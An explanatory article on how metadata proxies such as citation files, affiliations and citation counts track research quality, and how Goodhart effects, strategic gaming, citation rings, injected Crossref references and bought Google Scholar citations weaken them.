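# Metadata proxies for research credibility: how well they track quality and how easily they are gamed

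## What metadata proxies are and how gaming weakens them

A metadata proxy is an easily read signal about a research artifact that people or programs use in place of a quality that is harder to check. A research artifact may be a paper, a preprint (a paper made public before or without peer review), a dataset, a trained model, or a code repository (the folder of code and documents that a project keeps on a hosting site such as GitHub). Metadata is information about an artifact, such as its authors, their institution, its links and its citations, as opposed to its content. Checking whether a paper's result holds can take an expert weeks, while looking up how often it has been cited takes seconds, so people and programs often judge papers by their citations.

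A program could rank code repositories by a score out of four without ever running the code. It would give one point each for a citation file (a short text file named CITATION.cff that states how to cite the software), an author's listed university affiliation, a link to arXiv (the large preprint server), and a README, the project's front page, whose words resemble the vocabulary of research that people already trust. Vocabulary is not strictly metadata, since the program computes it from the text, but it belongs here because it is also easy to check and stands in for credibility.

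The scorer is invented, but its parts have real counterparts. *Recipe for Discovery* (2025) describes a pipeline that finds repositories tied to a given university by matching the university's keywords and email domain against repository descriptions, README files and user profiles. The pipeline also looks for files such as a code of conduct, a contributing guide and a security policy. It is meant to find repositories rather than grade them, but a search tool that sorted by the same fields would already be half of the invented scorer.

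Reviewers, funders and hiring committees rely on similar shortcuts. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, cite a Springer Nature survey of 3,827 researchers. In it, 16% said assessors judged their work entirely by indicators, 39% said mostly by indicators, and only 2% said the assessment was purely qualitative. Alam (2026), in *Where Do Your Citations Come From?*, objects that the usual citation metrics, now standard in hiring, promotion and funding, count a citation from a co-author the same as one from a stranger.

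People who build training data for language models also use metadata proxies. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) paired arXiv papers from the same subfield and period and labelled the more cited paper in each pair as preferred, which gave 720,341 pairs. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) also drew its training data from arXiv, but used models for much of the sorting. For one stage of training, a small model removed clearly defective papers and left 1.8 million. For another, stricter rules on length and layout and a stronger model's scores cut the pool to 356,000.

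### Four meanings of quality

"Quality" can mean at least four things here, and a proxy that tracks one of them may be useless for another.

Someone who builds on a piece of work needs it to be sound. Work is sound if its result is true, or its code works as documented, and another person who repeats the work gets the same answer.

Expert judgement is broader. Thelwall and Yang report that academics usually define research quality as rigour, originality and significance. Rigour is the care that lowers the chance of a false conclusion. It overlaps with soundness but isn't the same, because a careful study can still be wrong by bad luck. A sound replication may also score badly for originality. In the UK's Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of university research, panels of senior academics use this kind of judgement to grade each output from one star (nationally relevant)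 to four (world leading).

Influence is the extent to which later work takes up an artifact. Citations measure it roughly. How far they agree with expert judgement is a separate empirical question, and the two can differ. Thelwall and Yang give the example of a study that disproves earlier ones and so ends a line of enquiry, which is useful to science but leaves few people with a reason to cite the study. Researchers also cite some work only to criticise it.

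An artifact is useful as training data if a model performs better after learning from it. *Four Shades of Life Sciences* (2025), which presents a dataset for detecting disinformation, compared the 10% most cited scientific articles with articles chosen regardless of citations, on the theory that citations mark rigour and good style. It found no significant difference in how well the two sets worked as training data, though a single classification task is weak evidence.

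### Constructs, indicators and metrics

*Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (Malviya-Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues, 2026), a review of metrics for research software, distinguishes between constructs, indicators and metrics. A construct is an abstract property that someone cares about, such as maintainability or scientific impact. An indicator is an observable signal believed to accompany that property. A metric is a defined, repeatable computation that puts a value on the indicator. The review gives the example of GitHub stars, which users can give a repository to bookmark it. Anyone can count stars exactly, but the count doesn't establish whether stars indicate scientific impact.

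In the invented scorer, the construct is soundness, the indicator is the presence of a citation file, and the metric is a rule that gives one point if the repository's top folder contains a file with the right name. A project that gives full citation instructions in its README but has no such file gets no point. An engineer can easily fix that flaw in the metric. Gaming, which means changing the proxy without improving the quality it stands for, breaks the link between indicator and construct even when the metric works perfectly. A better file detector would not help, because an author who games the scorer does add the file.

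### What one signal is worth, and what four are worth

How far a signal should move an opinion depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more common the signal is among good artifacts than among bad ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{signal})}{P(\text{unsound}\mid\text{signal})}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{unsound})}\times\frac{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{sound})}{P(\text{signal}\mid\text{unsound})}$$

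Suppose that 20% of repositories are sound, so the starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. Suppose also that the signal appears in 60% of sound repositories and 20% of unsound ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds that a repository with the signal is sound are then 0.75, a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 43%. The signal is useful because it more than doubles the probability that a repository is sound, but most repositories that have it are still unsound because unsound ones were so much more common to begin with.

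Suppose half of the unsound repositories without the signal now add it. They were 80% of the unsound group, so another 40% of that group gains the signal, bringing the total to 60%, the same rate as among sound repositories. The likelihood ratio is now 1, and the probability that a repository with the signal is sound falls back to 20%, the same as before checking for the signal, even though no repository has become better or worse. A missing signal is also no longer a warning, whereas before only 11% of repositories without it were sound. Honest authors with sound repositories lose credibility without having done anything. If half of the sound repositories that lack the signal add it too, the probability recovers only to 25%.

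Several signals together can be stronger evidence than one. If four signals are independent within the sound group and within the unsound group, so that having one makes no other more likely, their likelihood ratios multiply. Four ratios of 3 give 81, which raises the odds that a paper is sound from 0.25 to 20.25, a probability of about 95%. A reader might take a score of four out of four to mean a probability about that high.

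But suppose that authors start from a project template that comes with a citation file, an affiliation line, an arXiv link and a README in the approved style. Then either all four signals appear or none do, so the other three add no information after the first, and the probability stays at 43%. The score is four out of four in both cases, so the reader has to know how the signals got there to interpret it. Real signals probably fall between these two cases, since people at universities are also more likely to post preprints and to write in the style of academic papers.

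| Case, out of 10,000 repositories (2,000 sound) | Sound, with signal | Unsound, with signal | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal, no gaming | 1,200 | 1,600 | 43% |
| Half of the unsound without it add it | 1,200 | 4,800 | 20% |
| Half of all repositories without it add it | 1,600 | 4,800 | 25% |
| Four independent signals, all present | 259 | 13 | 95% |
| Four signals from one template | 1,200 | 1,600 | 43% |

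Requiring all four signals to reach the 95% also excludes 87% of the sound repositories, because only 259 of the 2,000 have all four.

### Why some signals survive

All of this assumes that unsound authors can easily add the signal. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) worked out when a signal stays informative even though people can choose to acquire it. In his example, an employer can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. Workers in one group produce 1 and workers in the other produce 2, regardless of schooling. Reaching a level of education $y$ requires $y$ in money, time and strain from the less productive group, but only $y/2$ from the more productive group. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least $y^*$ of education and 1 to everyone else.

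A less productive worker stays out of school if $1 > 2 - y^*$. A more productive worker goes to school if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold whenever $y^*$ lies between 1 and 2. The employer's belief that educated workers are more productive is then correct, even though they learned nothing useful in school. This result requires education to cost less productive workers more. If it cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

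The citation file fails this test because adding one is equally quick whether or not the code works. *A Practical Primer on Software Citation in Research* (2026) recommends one to people who publish research software and lists tools that generate it. A script that reruns the experiments and reproduces the published results is a better candidate, because it takes little effort to provide when the results are real and a lot of forgery when they are not. Spence adds in a footnote that a signal can work for one kind of ability and fail for another. Quality also has different meanings, so a citation file might be a fair sign that an author looks after the repository but a poor sign that its results are right.

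Spence calls observable traits that a person can change "signals" and those that nobody can change at will, such as age, "indices". For most authors, a university affiliation is closer to an index, at least in the short run. That makes it harder to game, but it also means a sound researcher without an affiliation can't easily get one.

A signal can quickly lose value when it suddenly becomes easier to produce. The freelance marketplace Freelancer.com gave some of its workers an AI tool that writes cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that access to the tool made letters fit the job posts more closely, and that the correlation between a well-fitted letter and a callback fell by 52%. Employers turned to work histories instead. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints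 and found that the use of language models had reversed the relationship between complex writing and paper quality. This is a stronger effect than in the repository example, where gaming only pushed the likelihood ratio down to 1. A reversal takes the ratio below 1, so a reader who still trusts the old signal does worse than one who ignores it.

### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Manheim (2020) notes in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that the psychologist Donald Campbell independently made a similar point in the same decade. Campbell's law adds that the more people rely on an indicator to make decisions,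 the more it corrupts the process it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's cases was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to the test, which made the scores useless as a measure and also ruined the teaching.

Neither law explains how a proxy stops tracking its target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, two of which can operate without anyone cheating or even reacting to the proxy.

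Regressional Goodhart occurs when someone selects the items that score highest on an imperfect measure. If the measure is the true goal plus random noise, $M = G + \text{noise}$, the items with the highest $M$ tend to have both a high $G$ and lucky noise, so they tend to be worse than their scores suggest. If quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width, an artifact that scores four points above average is on average only two points better. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking a basketball team by height alone. It calls regressional Goodhart the easiest mechanism to beat ("just use Bayes"), since a reader who knows how noisy the measure is can discount the score accordingly.

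Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate. A proxy that works in the ordinary range may mean something else at extreme values. For example, a README that shares a fair amount of vocabulary with trusted papers probably comes from the same field, but one that matches them almost perfectly may be a copy.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the judge's own intervention changes the proxy. For example, if a hosting site automatically added a citation file to every repository, readers could learn nothing about a repository's credibility from the file's presence, even though nobody had acted in bad faith.

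The arithmetic above, in which unsound authors add the signal, is a case of adversarial Goodhart, where people respond to a measure in ways that serve their own goals. The usual example is a supposedly true story from colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them.

One reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful and that "regressional" hardly seems to be what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection is fair as a point about what Goodhart meant, but the regressional effect still matters to people who use proxies, because the top items in a ranking tend to be worse than their scores suggest even when everyone is honest.

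The damage from gaming depends on how wrong the measure can be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that which form occurs depends on the tails of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal. The strong form becomes more likely when the tails are heavy, meaning that huge discrepancies are rare but not extremely rare. A score capped at four at least limits how much a single repository can be overrated, whereas a raw count has no cap.

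### Authors who respond to the rule

Computer scientists study the adversarial case under the name of strategic classification. In the model of Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, a player called Jury publishes a rule $f$ that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features $x$. A player called Contestant sees the rule and may change those features to $x'$ before the judging, at a cost $c(x,x')$. Contestant picks

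$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_{x'}\;\bigl[f(x')-c(x,x')\bigr],$$

the new features that bring the best verdict net of what the move costs. Acceptance counts as $+1$ and rejection as $-1$, so getting in is worth 2, and a rejected Contestant moves exactly when the cheapest acceptable set of features costs less than 2. The paper's opening illustration is a school that admits children by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Books are cheap, and parents can fill an attic with volumes nobody will read.

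We can apply this to the invented scorer by supposing that a search site's first page shows only repositories with three or more points. An author with no university post and code that does not work starts at zero. Adding a citation file takes ten minutes, adding an arXiv link takes one, and a language model will rewrite the README in the right vocabulary almost as soon as it is asked. If a place on the first page is worth half an hour to the author, the repository will get there with code that still does not work.

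Hardt and colleagues do not think keeping a rule secret is a robust defence against gaming, because rules leak and outsiders can work them out from the decisions. They instead design the rule to anticipate how people will respond to it. For a broad class of cost functions, they give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best accuracy any rule can reach when people game it, although for cost functions in general the problem is computationally intractable (NP-hard). On real review spam from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming.

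In simple cases, a decision-maker who anticipates gaming sets a higher cut-off, which burdens some qualified people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a small example. Everyone with a feature value of 50 or more is qualified, so a cut-off of 50 would be perfect if nobody gamed it. To keep out unqualified people who can raise their value, the decision-maker moves the cut-off to 52. Qualified people at 50 and 51 must then spend effort to reach 52. *Gaming Helps!* (2020) summarises earlier work that found this burden to be general, and found that outcomes become unfair when some people can game more easily than others.

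Raising the passing score on the repository scorer is harmful as well as wasteful. Three of its four points take almost no effort to earn, so a site that requires all four is in effect testing for university affiliation. Such a site rejects working code from unaffiliated authors while accepting broken code from professors.

### When the effort improves the work

Some changes of features are what a judge should want, although Hardt and colleagues treat every change as something to defend against. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use cause and effect to tell the two kinds of change apart. Their example is a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing may make people more skilled, in which case the company's rule produces better engineers. But it may be that skilled people just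 contribute more, and then an applicant who adds contributions improves the application without gaining any skill. The data on applicants can look the same either way.

They define the improvement that a rule brings about as the average true quality after people have responded to it, minus the average before:

$$I(f)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\text{ after the response to }f\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,Y\,]$$

If $I(f)$ is above zero, the rule rewards improvement; otherwise it rewards gaming. $I(f)$ can be above zero even if the feature has no effect on quality, as long as the easiest way to change the feature is to improve quality. One example is a check that the code reproduces a published table. Matching output does not make the code sound, but fixing the code may well be easier than faking the match.

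Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask what a judge can achieve by choosing how to weight the features being scored. In their example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both, cheating raises only the test score, and looking up answers online raises only the homework score. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of study adds 2 marks to each score and an hour of either shortcut adds 3 marks to one score. If the test is the whole grade, an hour of cheating earns 3 marks and an hour of study earns 2. If each score counts for half, study earns 2 and a shortcut 1.5, and any test weight between one third and two thirds makes study the best use of an hour. If a shortcut added 5 marks, half an hour of each would beat an hour of study on both scores, so no weighting would make study the best choice.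 They prove that, in general, a judge can reward the intended effort unless people can redirect that effort in a way that improves their features more. Whenever some reasonable scoring rule can reward the intended effort, a weighted sum can too.

The repository scorer fails this test because an hour spent finding a bug doesn't raise any of its four features. No choice of weights can fix this, so the scorer would need another feature that increases with debugging.

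Even then, in the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people improve when real improvement is easy and manipulate when it is hard. Those just short of the threshold gamble on easy manipulation either way, because a small push is likely to be enough. An author one point below the first page is therefore more likely to add a citation file just for show than one with no hope of getting there.

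A designer cannot tell from a correlation whether a new feature would reward real work. Repositories with automated tests may be sounder because writing tests exposes bugs, or because careful people write tests. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure for designing rules that reward improvement must solve a causal problem of this kind. *Gaming Helps!* describes how a judge who does not know which features matter can publish a rule, let people respond to it, and see which changes are followed by better outcomes. This works only if someone eventually measures the outcomes, which for a repository means running the code.

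## What citation counts measure and how they are inflated

A citation count is the number of later works that list a paper in their references. It should be harder to game than the citation file in the invented scorer, because other people have to supply the citations. How well it tracks quality depends partly on why people cite the paper.

### Why researchers cite a paper

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic justification for counting citations, which is that authors cite earlier work to acknowledge that they used it, so a count shows how often a paper has proved useful. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, list other reasons for citing that this theory leaves out. Authors also cite papers as background, to refute them, or to show an improvement on work they didn't use. They favour well-known scholars, friends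 and editors. Some citations are added to satisfy reviewers. Besançon (2025), in *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, mentions the familiar case of a reviewer who asks authors to cite the reviewer's own papers.

*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* takes the bleaker view that authors choose references mainly to persuade, and only secondarily for relevance and validity. Studies with strong, statistically significant results that support the citing author's case therefore get more citations. Even Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, held that citations reflect a source's usefulness rather than its quality.

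Many citations also misreport the paper they point to. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 review of the medical literature, which estimated that 25.4% of citations contained some error about what the source reported and 11.9% contained a major one. Estimates from single studies ranged from 6.7% to more than 80%, so the figure is uncertain, but citation counts clearly include some citations by authors who misread the paper or perhaps never opened it.

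The usual statistical reply, that these imperfections average out over enough papers, is reasonable for a large department. But averaging doesn't help someone judging one paper, and it can't remove a bias that pushes every count in the same direction.

### Comparing papers across fields and years

Biologists publish more papers with longer reference lists than historians do, and old papers have had more time to collect citations than new ones. Normalisation corrects for both by dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field and year. Thelwall and colleagues first take logarithms, which gives the normalised log-transformed citation score:

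$$\text{NLCS}_k=\frac{\ln(1+c_k)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(1+c_i)}$$

Here $c_k$ is the paper's citation count and the sum runs over all $n$ papers from its field and year. A score of 1 is average.

Suppose five biology papers from one year have 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 citations, and five history papers from the same year have 0, 0, 1, 3 and 7. The biology paper with 15 citations scores 1. The biology paper with 7 citations scores 0.75, while the history paper with 7 citations scores 2.5.

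The logarithm keeps one heavily cited paper from sharply lowering the scores of the rest. If the top biology paper had 6,300 citations instead of 63, dividing raw counts by the raw average would cut the score of the paper with 15 citations from 0.63 to 0.01. With logarithms, its score would fall from 1 to 0.75.

When a paper's citations are compared with the average for its field, the result depends on how the fields are defined. *Why are co-authored academic articles more cited (2022)* used the 326 narrow fields of Scopus, Elsevier's database of selected journals, over seven years, which gives up to 2,282 averages. Scopus assigns fields mainly by journal, which can misclassify papers. For example, it lists the large *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* under both acoustics and miscellaneous arts and humanities. One of the journal's papers, on a signal-processing technique, has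 99 citations. Papers like that raise the humanities average, so actual humanities papers in the same category look worse than they are.

Normalisation can't do much for very new papers either. *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality? (2022)* treats three years of citations as usually enough for a reliable count. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, sampled papers from 2025 and 2026 in four fields, and in three of those fields the median paper had no citations. Ranking the papers in those three fields by citations would leave at least half of them tied, whatever their quality.

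### Agreement with expert judgement

The largest test uses panel scores from the UK's national assessments. For *The Metric Tide*, a 2015 review of research metrics, two statisticians compared these scores with citation data for about 25,000 articles published in 2008. According to a summary by Thelwall and colleagues, raw citation counts correlated with panel scores at 0.2 across all fields and field-normalised counts at 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation reached 0.7 in clinical medicine and 0.6 in chemistry, physics and biology, but was below 0.3 in most of the social sciences, arts and humanities. A few correlations were negative, though some samples were tiny (one had 15 articles).

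That analysis counted a paper more than once if authors at different universities submitted it. Thelwall and colleagues removed duplicates within each field and repeated the test using provisional scores from the 2021 assessment for 87,739 articles in 34 fields. Normalised citations correlated positively with quality in every field, with correlations ranging from 0.02 to 0.57.

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, where reviewers give numerical scores. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) compared those scores with citations per month for 15,002 accepted papers on OpenReview, a site that hosts conference reviews. The correlation was 0.193 overall and even weaker at the two large conferences ICLR and NeurIPS.

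The table's last column converts each correlation into the probability that the more cited of two random papers is also the better rated, where 50% is no better than a coin toss. For bell-shaped data with correlation $r$, this probability is $\tfrac{1}{2}+\arcsin(r)/\pi$. Real scores have ties and long tails, so the column is only a rough guide.

| Papers | Correlation of citations with expert scores | Chance that the more cited paper is the better rated |
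|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, UK assessment 2021 | 0.57 | 69% |
| Mathematical sciences, UK assessment 2021 | 0.35 | 61% |
| Weakest field, UK assessment 2021 | 0.02 | 51% |
| All OpenReview venues | 0.193 | 56% |
| ICLR 2018–2023 | 0.148 | 55% |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023 | 0.085–0.103 | 53% |

Both datasets probably understate the relationship, because they leave out most of the bad work. UK universities submit what they consider their best papers, and Hoepner and colleagues had citation counts only for accepted papers. Conference scores are also noisy, so some of the disagreement between scores and citations comes from the reviewers. On the other hand, 11 of the UK's 34 panels could consult citation data when two assessors disagreed, which makes the correlation partly circular there. Assessors also scored about 370 outputs each in a year, so few could have checked many results in detail.

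Even very high citation counts don't guarantee quality. Thelwall and colleagues looked at the 25 articles with the highest normalised citation counts in each field, and no field had all 25 receive the top grade, "world-leading". Seven fields came close. In most of the others, an extremely highly cited article was more likely than not to receive a lower grade. Average grades rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of citations, so 100 extra citations mean much less for a paper that already has 1,000 than for one with few.

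Studies of whole departments report far higher correlations, such as 0.9 for psychology and 0.8 for music, because averaging over a department cancels much of the noise that affects single papers. These figures therefore overstate how well citations indicate the quality of a single paper. Thelwall and Yang report that ChatGPT's quality scores track departmental averages better than long-term citation rates do in most fields, even though ChatGPT was given only titles and abstracts.

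### Citations and replication

Expert scores also reward originality and significance, so replication comes closer to testing soundness alone.

In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared the citations of 80 studies that three large projects had tried to replicate. *Pandora's Box* puts the replication rates at 39% in psychology, 61% for 18 studies in economics and 62% for 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, by an average of 16 a year according to Times Higher Education's *Studies that fail to replicate 'get more citations'*.

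This is a big gap. *nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones (2024)*, a blog post that borrows the study's own title, quotes the benchmark the two economists gave: the average paper in *Nature* or *Science* at the time received about 40 citations a year. (Times Higher Education gives 38 to 44 citations as the gap between failed and successful papers in those two journals, apparently by misreading the same benchmark.)

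Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers apply lower standards when a result is interesting. If they are right, the journals may create part of the pattern through their choice of papers. A journal that accepts papers for being either very solid or very exciting will publish exciting papers that are less solid than the rest, even if the two qualities are unrelated across all research papers. In that case, the result may not hold for ordinary journals.

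The blog post objects that a single replication can't establish whether a paper is replicable. This is true, since replications can also fail by bad luck, but mislabelling unrelated to citations should shrink the citation gap rather than create one. The skew of citation counts is a more serious worry. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations within three years, while 1.3% receive more than 50. With 80 papers, a few highly cited ones that failed to replicate could shift the average substantially.

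Other evidence suggests that citations and replicability are unrelated rather than negatively related. Youyou, Yang and Uzzi (2023) trained a model to estimate from a paper's text how likely it was to replicate, and applied it to 14,126 papers from six leading psychology journals. The estimates, which are themselves a proxy for replicability, were unrelated to citations. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also states that citations don't predict replicability. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* quotes a 2020 analysis in which papers that failed to replicate "circulate through the literature as quickly as replicating papers".

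Within leading psychology journals, unsound papers are about as likely as sound ones to be highly cited, and possibly more likely. The papers themselves contain better evidence of soundness, because experts who read them predicted fairly well which results would replicate.

Researchers disagree about whether citations fall once a replication fails. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy saw no change in a sample of 80 papers. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters and Fiala found that critical comments published in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2020 had no effect on citations of the original papers, even when a comment diagnosed substantive problems. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 failed papers and estimated an average decline of 14%, which grew over time. A drop of that size leaves a failed paper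 with most of its citations and would be easy to miss in a sample as small as Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's.

*Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* identified 89 highly cited clinical studies that met its criteria. Only 24 of them had a suitable replication, so there was no way to check whether the findings of the other 65 replicate.

### Biases in who gets cited

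Papers in prestigious journals collect many citations, but this could be because those journals choose better papers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Newborn to Impact*, find higher average citation counts at higher-ranked computer science venues, with wide variation within each rank. They note that top venues also attract popular topics, well-known researchers and more papers with open code. Larivière and Gingras (2010) separated the journal's effect on citations from the paper's by finding identical papers published in two journals. The copy in the journal with the higher impact factor (the average number of citations to its recent papers) received about twice as many citations.

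Journal prestige and citation counts aren't independent, so a judge who adds them together counts some of the same evidence twice. Italy's national assessment used to do something like this, automatically classing an article as high quality if both it and its journal had enough citations.

Cumulative advantage, the tendency of fame to attract more fame, is easy to see in the data but hard to separate from merit, since good researchers become famous. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) tracked citations to papers that biomedical researchers had published before receiving a prestigious appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The appointment couldn't have changed those papers, yet their citations rose relative to those of matched papers. The effect was small, short-lived and much weaker than that of journal prestige.

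Studies disagree about whether women's papers are cited less than men's. Caplar, Tacchella and Birrer (2017) estimated that astronomy papers with a woman as first author received about 10% fewer citations than otherwise similar papers by men. Thelwall (2020) examined six million articles from seven English-speaking countries and found a small citation advantage for women in every country except the United States, where there was no practical difference. The two studies may both be right, because they cover different fields and control for different factors. If so, it would be a mistake to use a single correction factor for gender.

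Citation counts also depend on language and country. Di Bitetti and Ferreras (2017) found that papers in English received more citations than papers in other languages, after controlling for journal, year and length. Researchers also cite their compatriots disproportionately, and Spanakis, Alexandrou and Spinellis (2026), in *Citation Cliques in Low Impact Journals*, cite evidence that this inflates counts most in large national systems such as China's.

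### Citation rings and cliques

Some authors raise their citation counts by forming citation rings, groups whose members agree to cite one another whether or not the work is relevant. Paper mills, businesses that fabricate papers and sell authorship, can do this on a large scale. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 papers retracted in 2022. More than 90% came from three paper mills, and over 40% of those cited one another. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* puts the number of suspected paper-mill papers from the past 20 years above 400,000.

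Spanakis and colleagues looked for citation rings by analysing who cites whom. They ranked journals by Eigenfactor, a score that ignores a journal's citations to itself and gives more weight to citations from influential journals. They then matched 9,431 authors who published mostly in bottom-quarter journals with authors in the same subject who had similar output but published mostly in the top quarter. Those in low-impact journals cited their co-authors 6.7 times as often and returned citations 4.7 times as often. The absolute rates were tiny, though, with co-author citation averaging 0.0040 in the low-impact group and 0.0006 in the other.

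Spanakis and colleagues' detector flags an author only if both a general anomaly test and a separate score for inward-looking citation single that author out. It flagged 277 authors, 93.5% of whom published mostly in low-impact journals. The paper calls this figure "purity", but it does not measure how many of them cheated, which nobody checked. The design also raises the figure, because the team gave the most weight to the features that best separated the two groups of journals.

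The ten authors with the highest scores had published a median of five papers, often in regional journals on subjects such as Korean soil science. A small community writing in its own language about a narrow subject could produce the same pattern honestly. Spanakis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't firmly distinguish a cartel from a very specialised research group.

Alam offers a more modest tool, which sorts a researcher's citations by whether they come from the researcher, co-authors, colleagues at the same institution or outsiders. It labels a citation "unknown" if it lacks the metadata to classify it. Alam warns against using the tool's scores in hiring or promotion. The tool would also fail to detect citations that an author buys from strangers, because it would count them as coming from outsiders.

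### References that exist only in metadata

Some false citations appear only in a paper's metadata. When a publisher registers a paper's DOI, the permanent identifier used to locate it, it can also send the paper's reference list to Crossref, the registration agency. Databases such as OpenAlex and Dimensions use those lists to count citations. A publisher can therefore inflate the counts by adding references that aren't in the paper, and someone reading the PDF won't see them.

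*Sneaked references* (Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues, 2023) first documented references that were registered for a paper but did not appear in it. In three journals from one publisher, at least 5,978 of 65,836 registered references (9%) were absent from the papers, and they mainly benefited two authors. The databases also lost genuine references, and Liu and colleagues put the loss in that case study at 56%. The same records can therefore make one author's citation count too high and another's too low.

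In a larger case, a reader noticed that an article had 237 citations three months after publication. Besançon, Cabanac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of metadata manipulations*, traced 80,205 extra references to 2,782 records from the article's publisher, the *International Journal of Innovative Science and Research Technology*. The extra references all cited the same journal. One article gained 6,059 citations this way. OpenAlex listed about 1,800 citations for it, and Dimensions listed about 1,700.

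Besançon and colleagues compared three detectors:

- The simplest extracts the references from the PDF and checks whether Crossref has more of them. It overestimated the number of extra references by 7%, because the extraction software sometimes skips real ones.
- Another finds the last reference in the PDF and treats everything after it in the Crossref list as added. It works only if the false references come at the end.
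- The third searches the full text of the PDF for each registered reference. It makes no assumption about order, but a page header in the middle of a reference can throw it off.

The last two disagreed on 7.3% of the papers, although their totals differed by less than 1%.

When the team tried the simple count on 47 million documents, it flagged 4.2 million, far too many to check. This was partly because some papers keep references in supplementary files that the software never opened. Even a confirmed mismatch doesn't prove fraud. A defunct dentistry journal registered exactly 155 references for every paper, apparently because it kept sending Crossref the same list with only the first entries replaced. Besançon and colleagues could not definitively rule out a malfunction in the larger case either, and they saw no reason to blame the authors.

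### Bought citations on Google Scholar

Google Scholar is easier to manipulate because it indexes almost anything that looks like a paper. Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas (2013), in *The Google Scholar Experiment*, inflated citation counts there by uploading false papers. Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, invented a researcher at an invented university and had ChatGPT write 20 papers about fake news under that name. The papers cited only one another and some nonexistent papers by the same invented author.

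After the team posted the papers on three preprint servers, Google Scholar credited the invented author with 380 citations and an h-index of 19, meaning 19 papers with at least 19 citations each. The author became the 36th most cited scholar on the site under the topic "Fake News". Google Scholar counted the citations of the nonexistent papers too. The citations remained after one server deleted its copies two weeks later.

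Ibrahim and colleagues then paid what they call a small fee for 50 citations to their invented author, from a company that advertised an "H-index & Citations Booster". The citations appeared in five papers within weeks. Four of the papers discussed the politics of fake news but appeared in one special issue of a chemistry journal. Two of the five cited none of their listed references in the main text.

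This matters because people rely on Google Scholar. In a survey of professors at ten leading universities, most respondents said they considered citations when judging candidates, and over 60% of those who did got the counts mainly from Google Scholar. Only 574 of the more than 30,000 professors contacted replied, so the percentages are uncertain.

Scopus is less exposed to this because a board selects the journals it covers. When Ibrahim and colleagues looked up five authors with suspicious profiles in Scopus instead, 96% of those authors' peak-year citations disappeared, compared with 43% for matched ordinary authors. A committee that switches to Scopus will exclude most fake citations, but also a large share of legitimate ones, including those from preprints. OpenAlex and Dimensions have a different weakness because they import whatever publishers register with Crossref.

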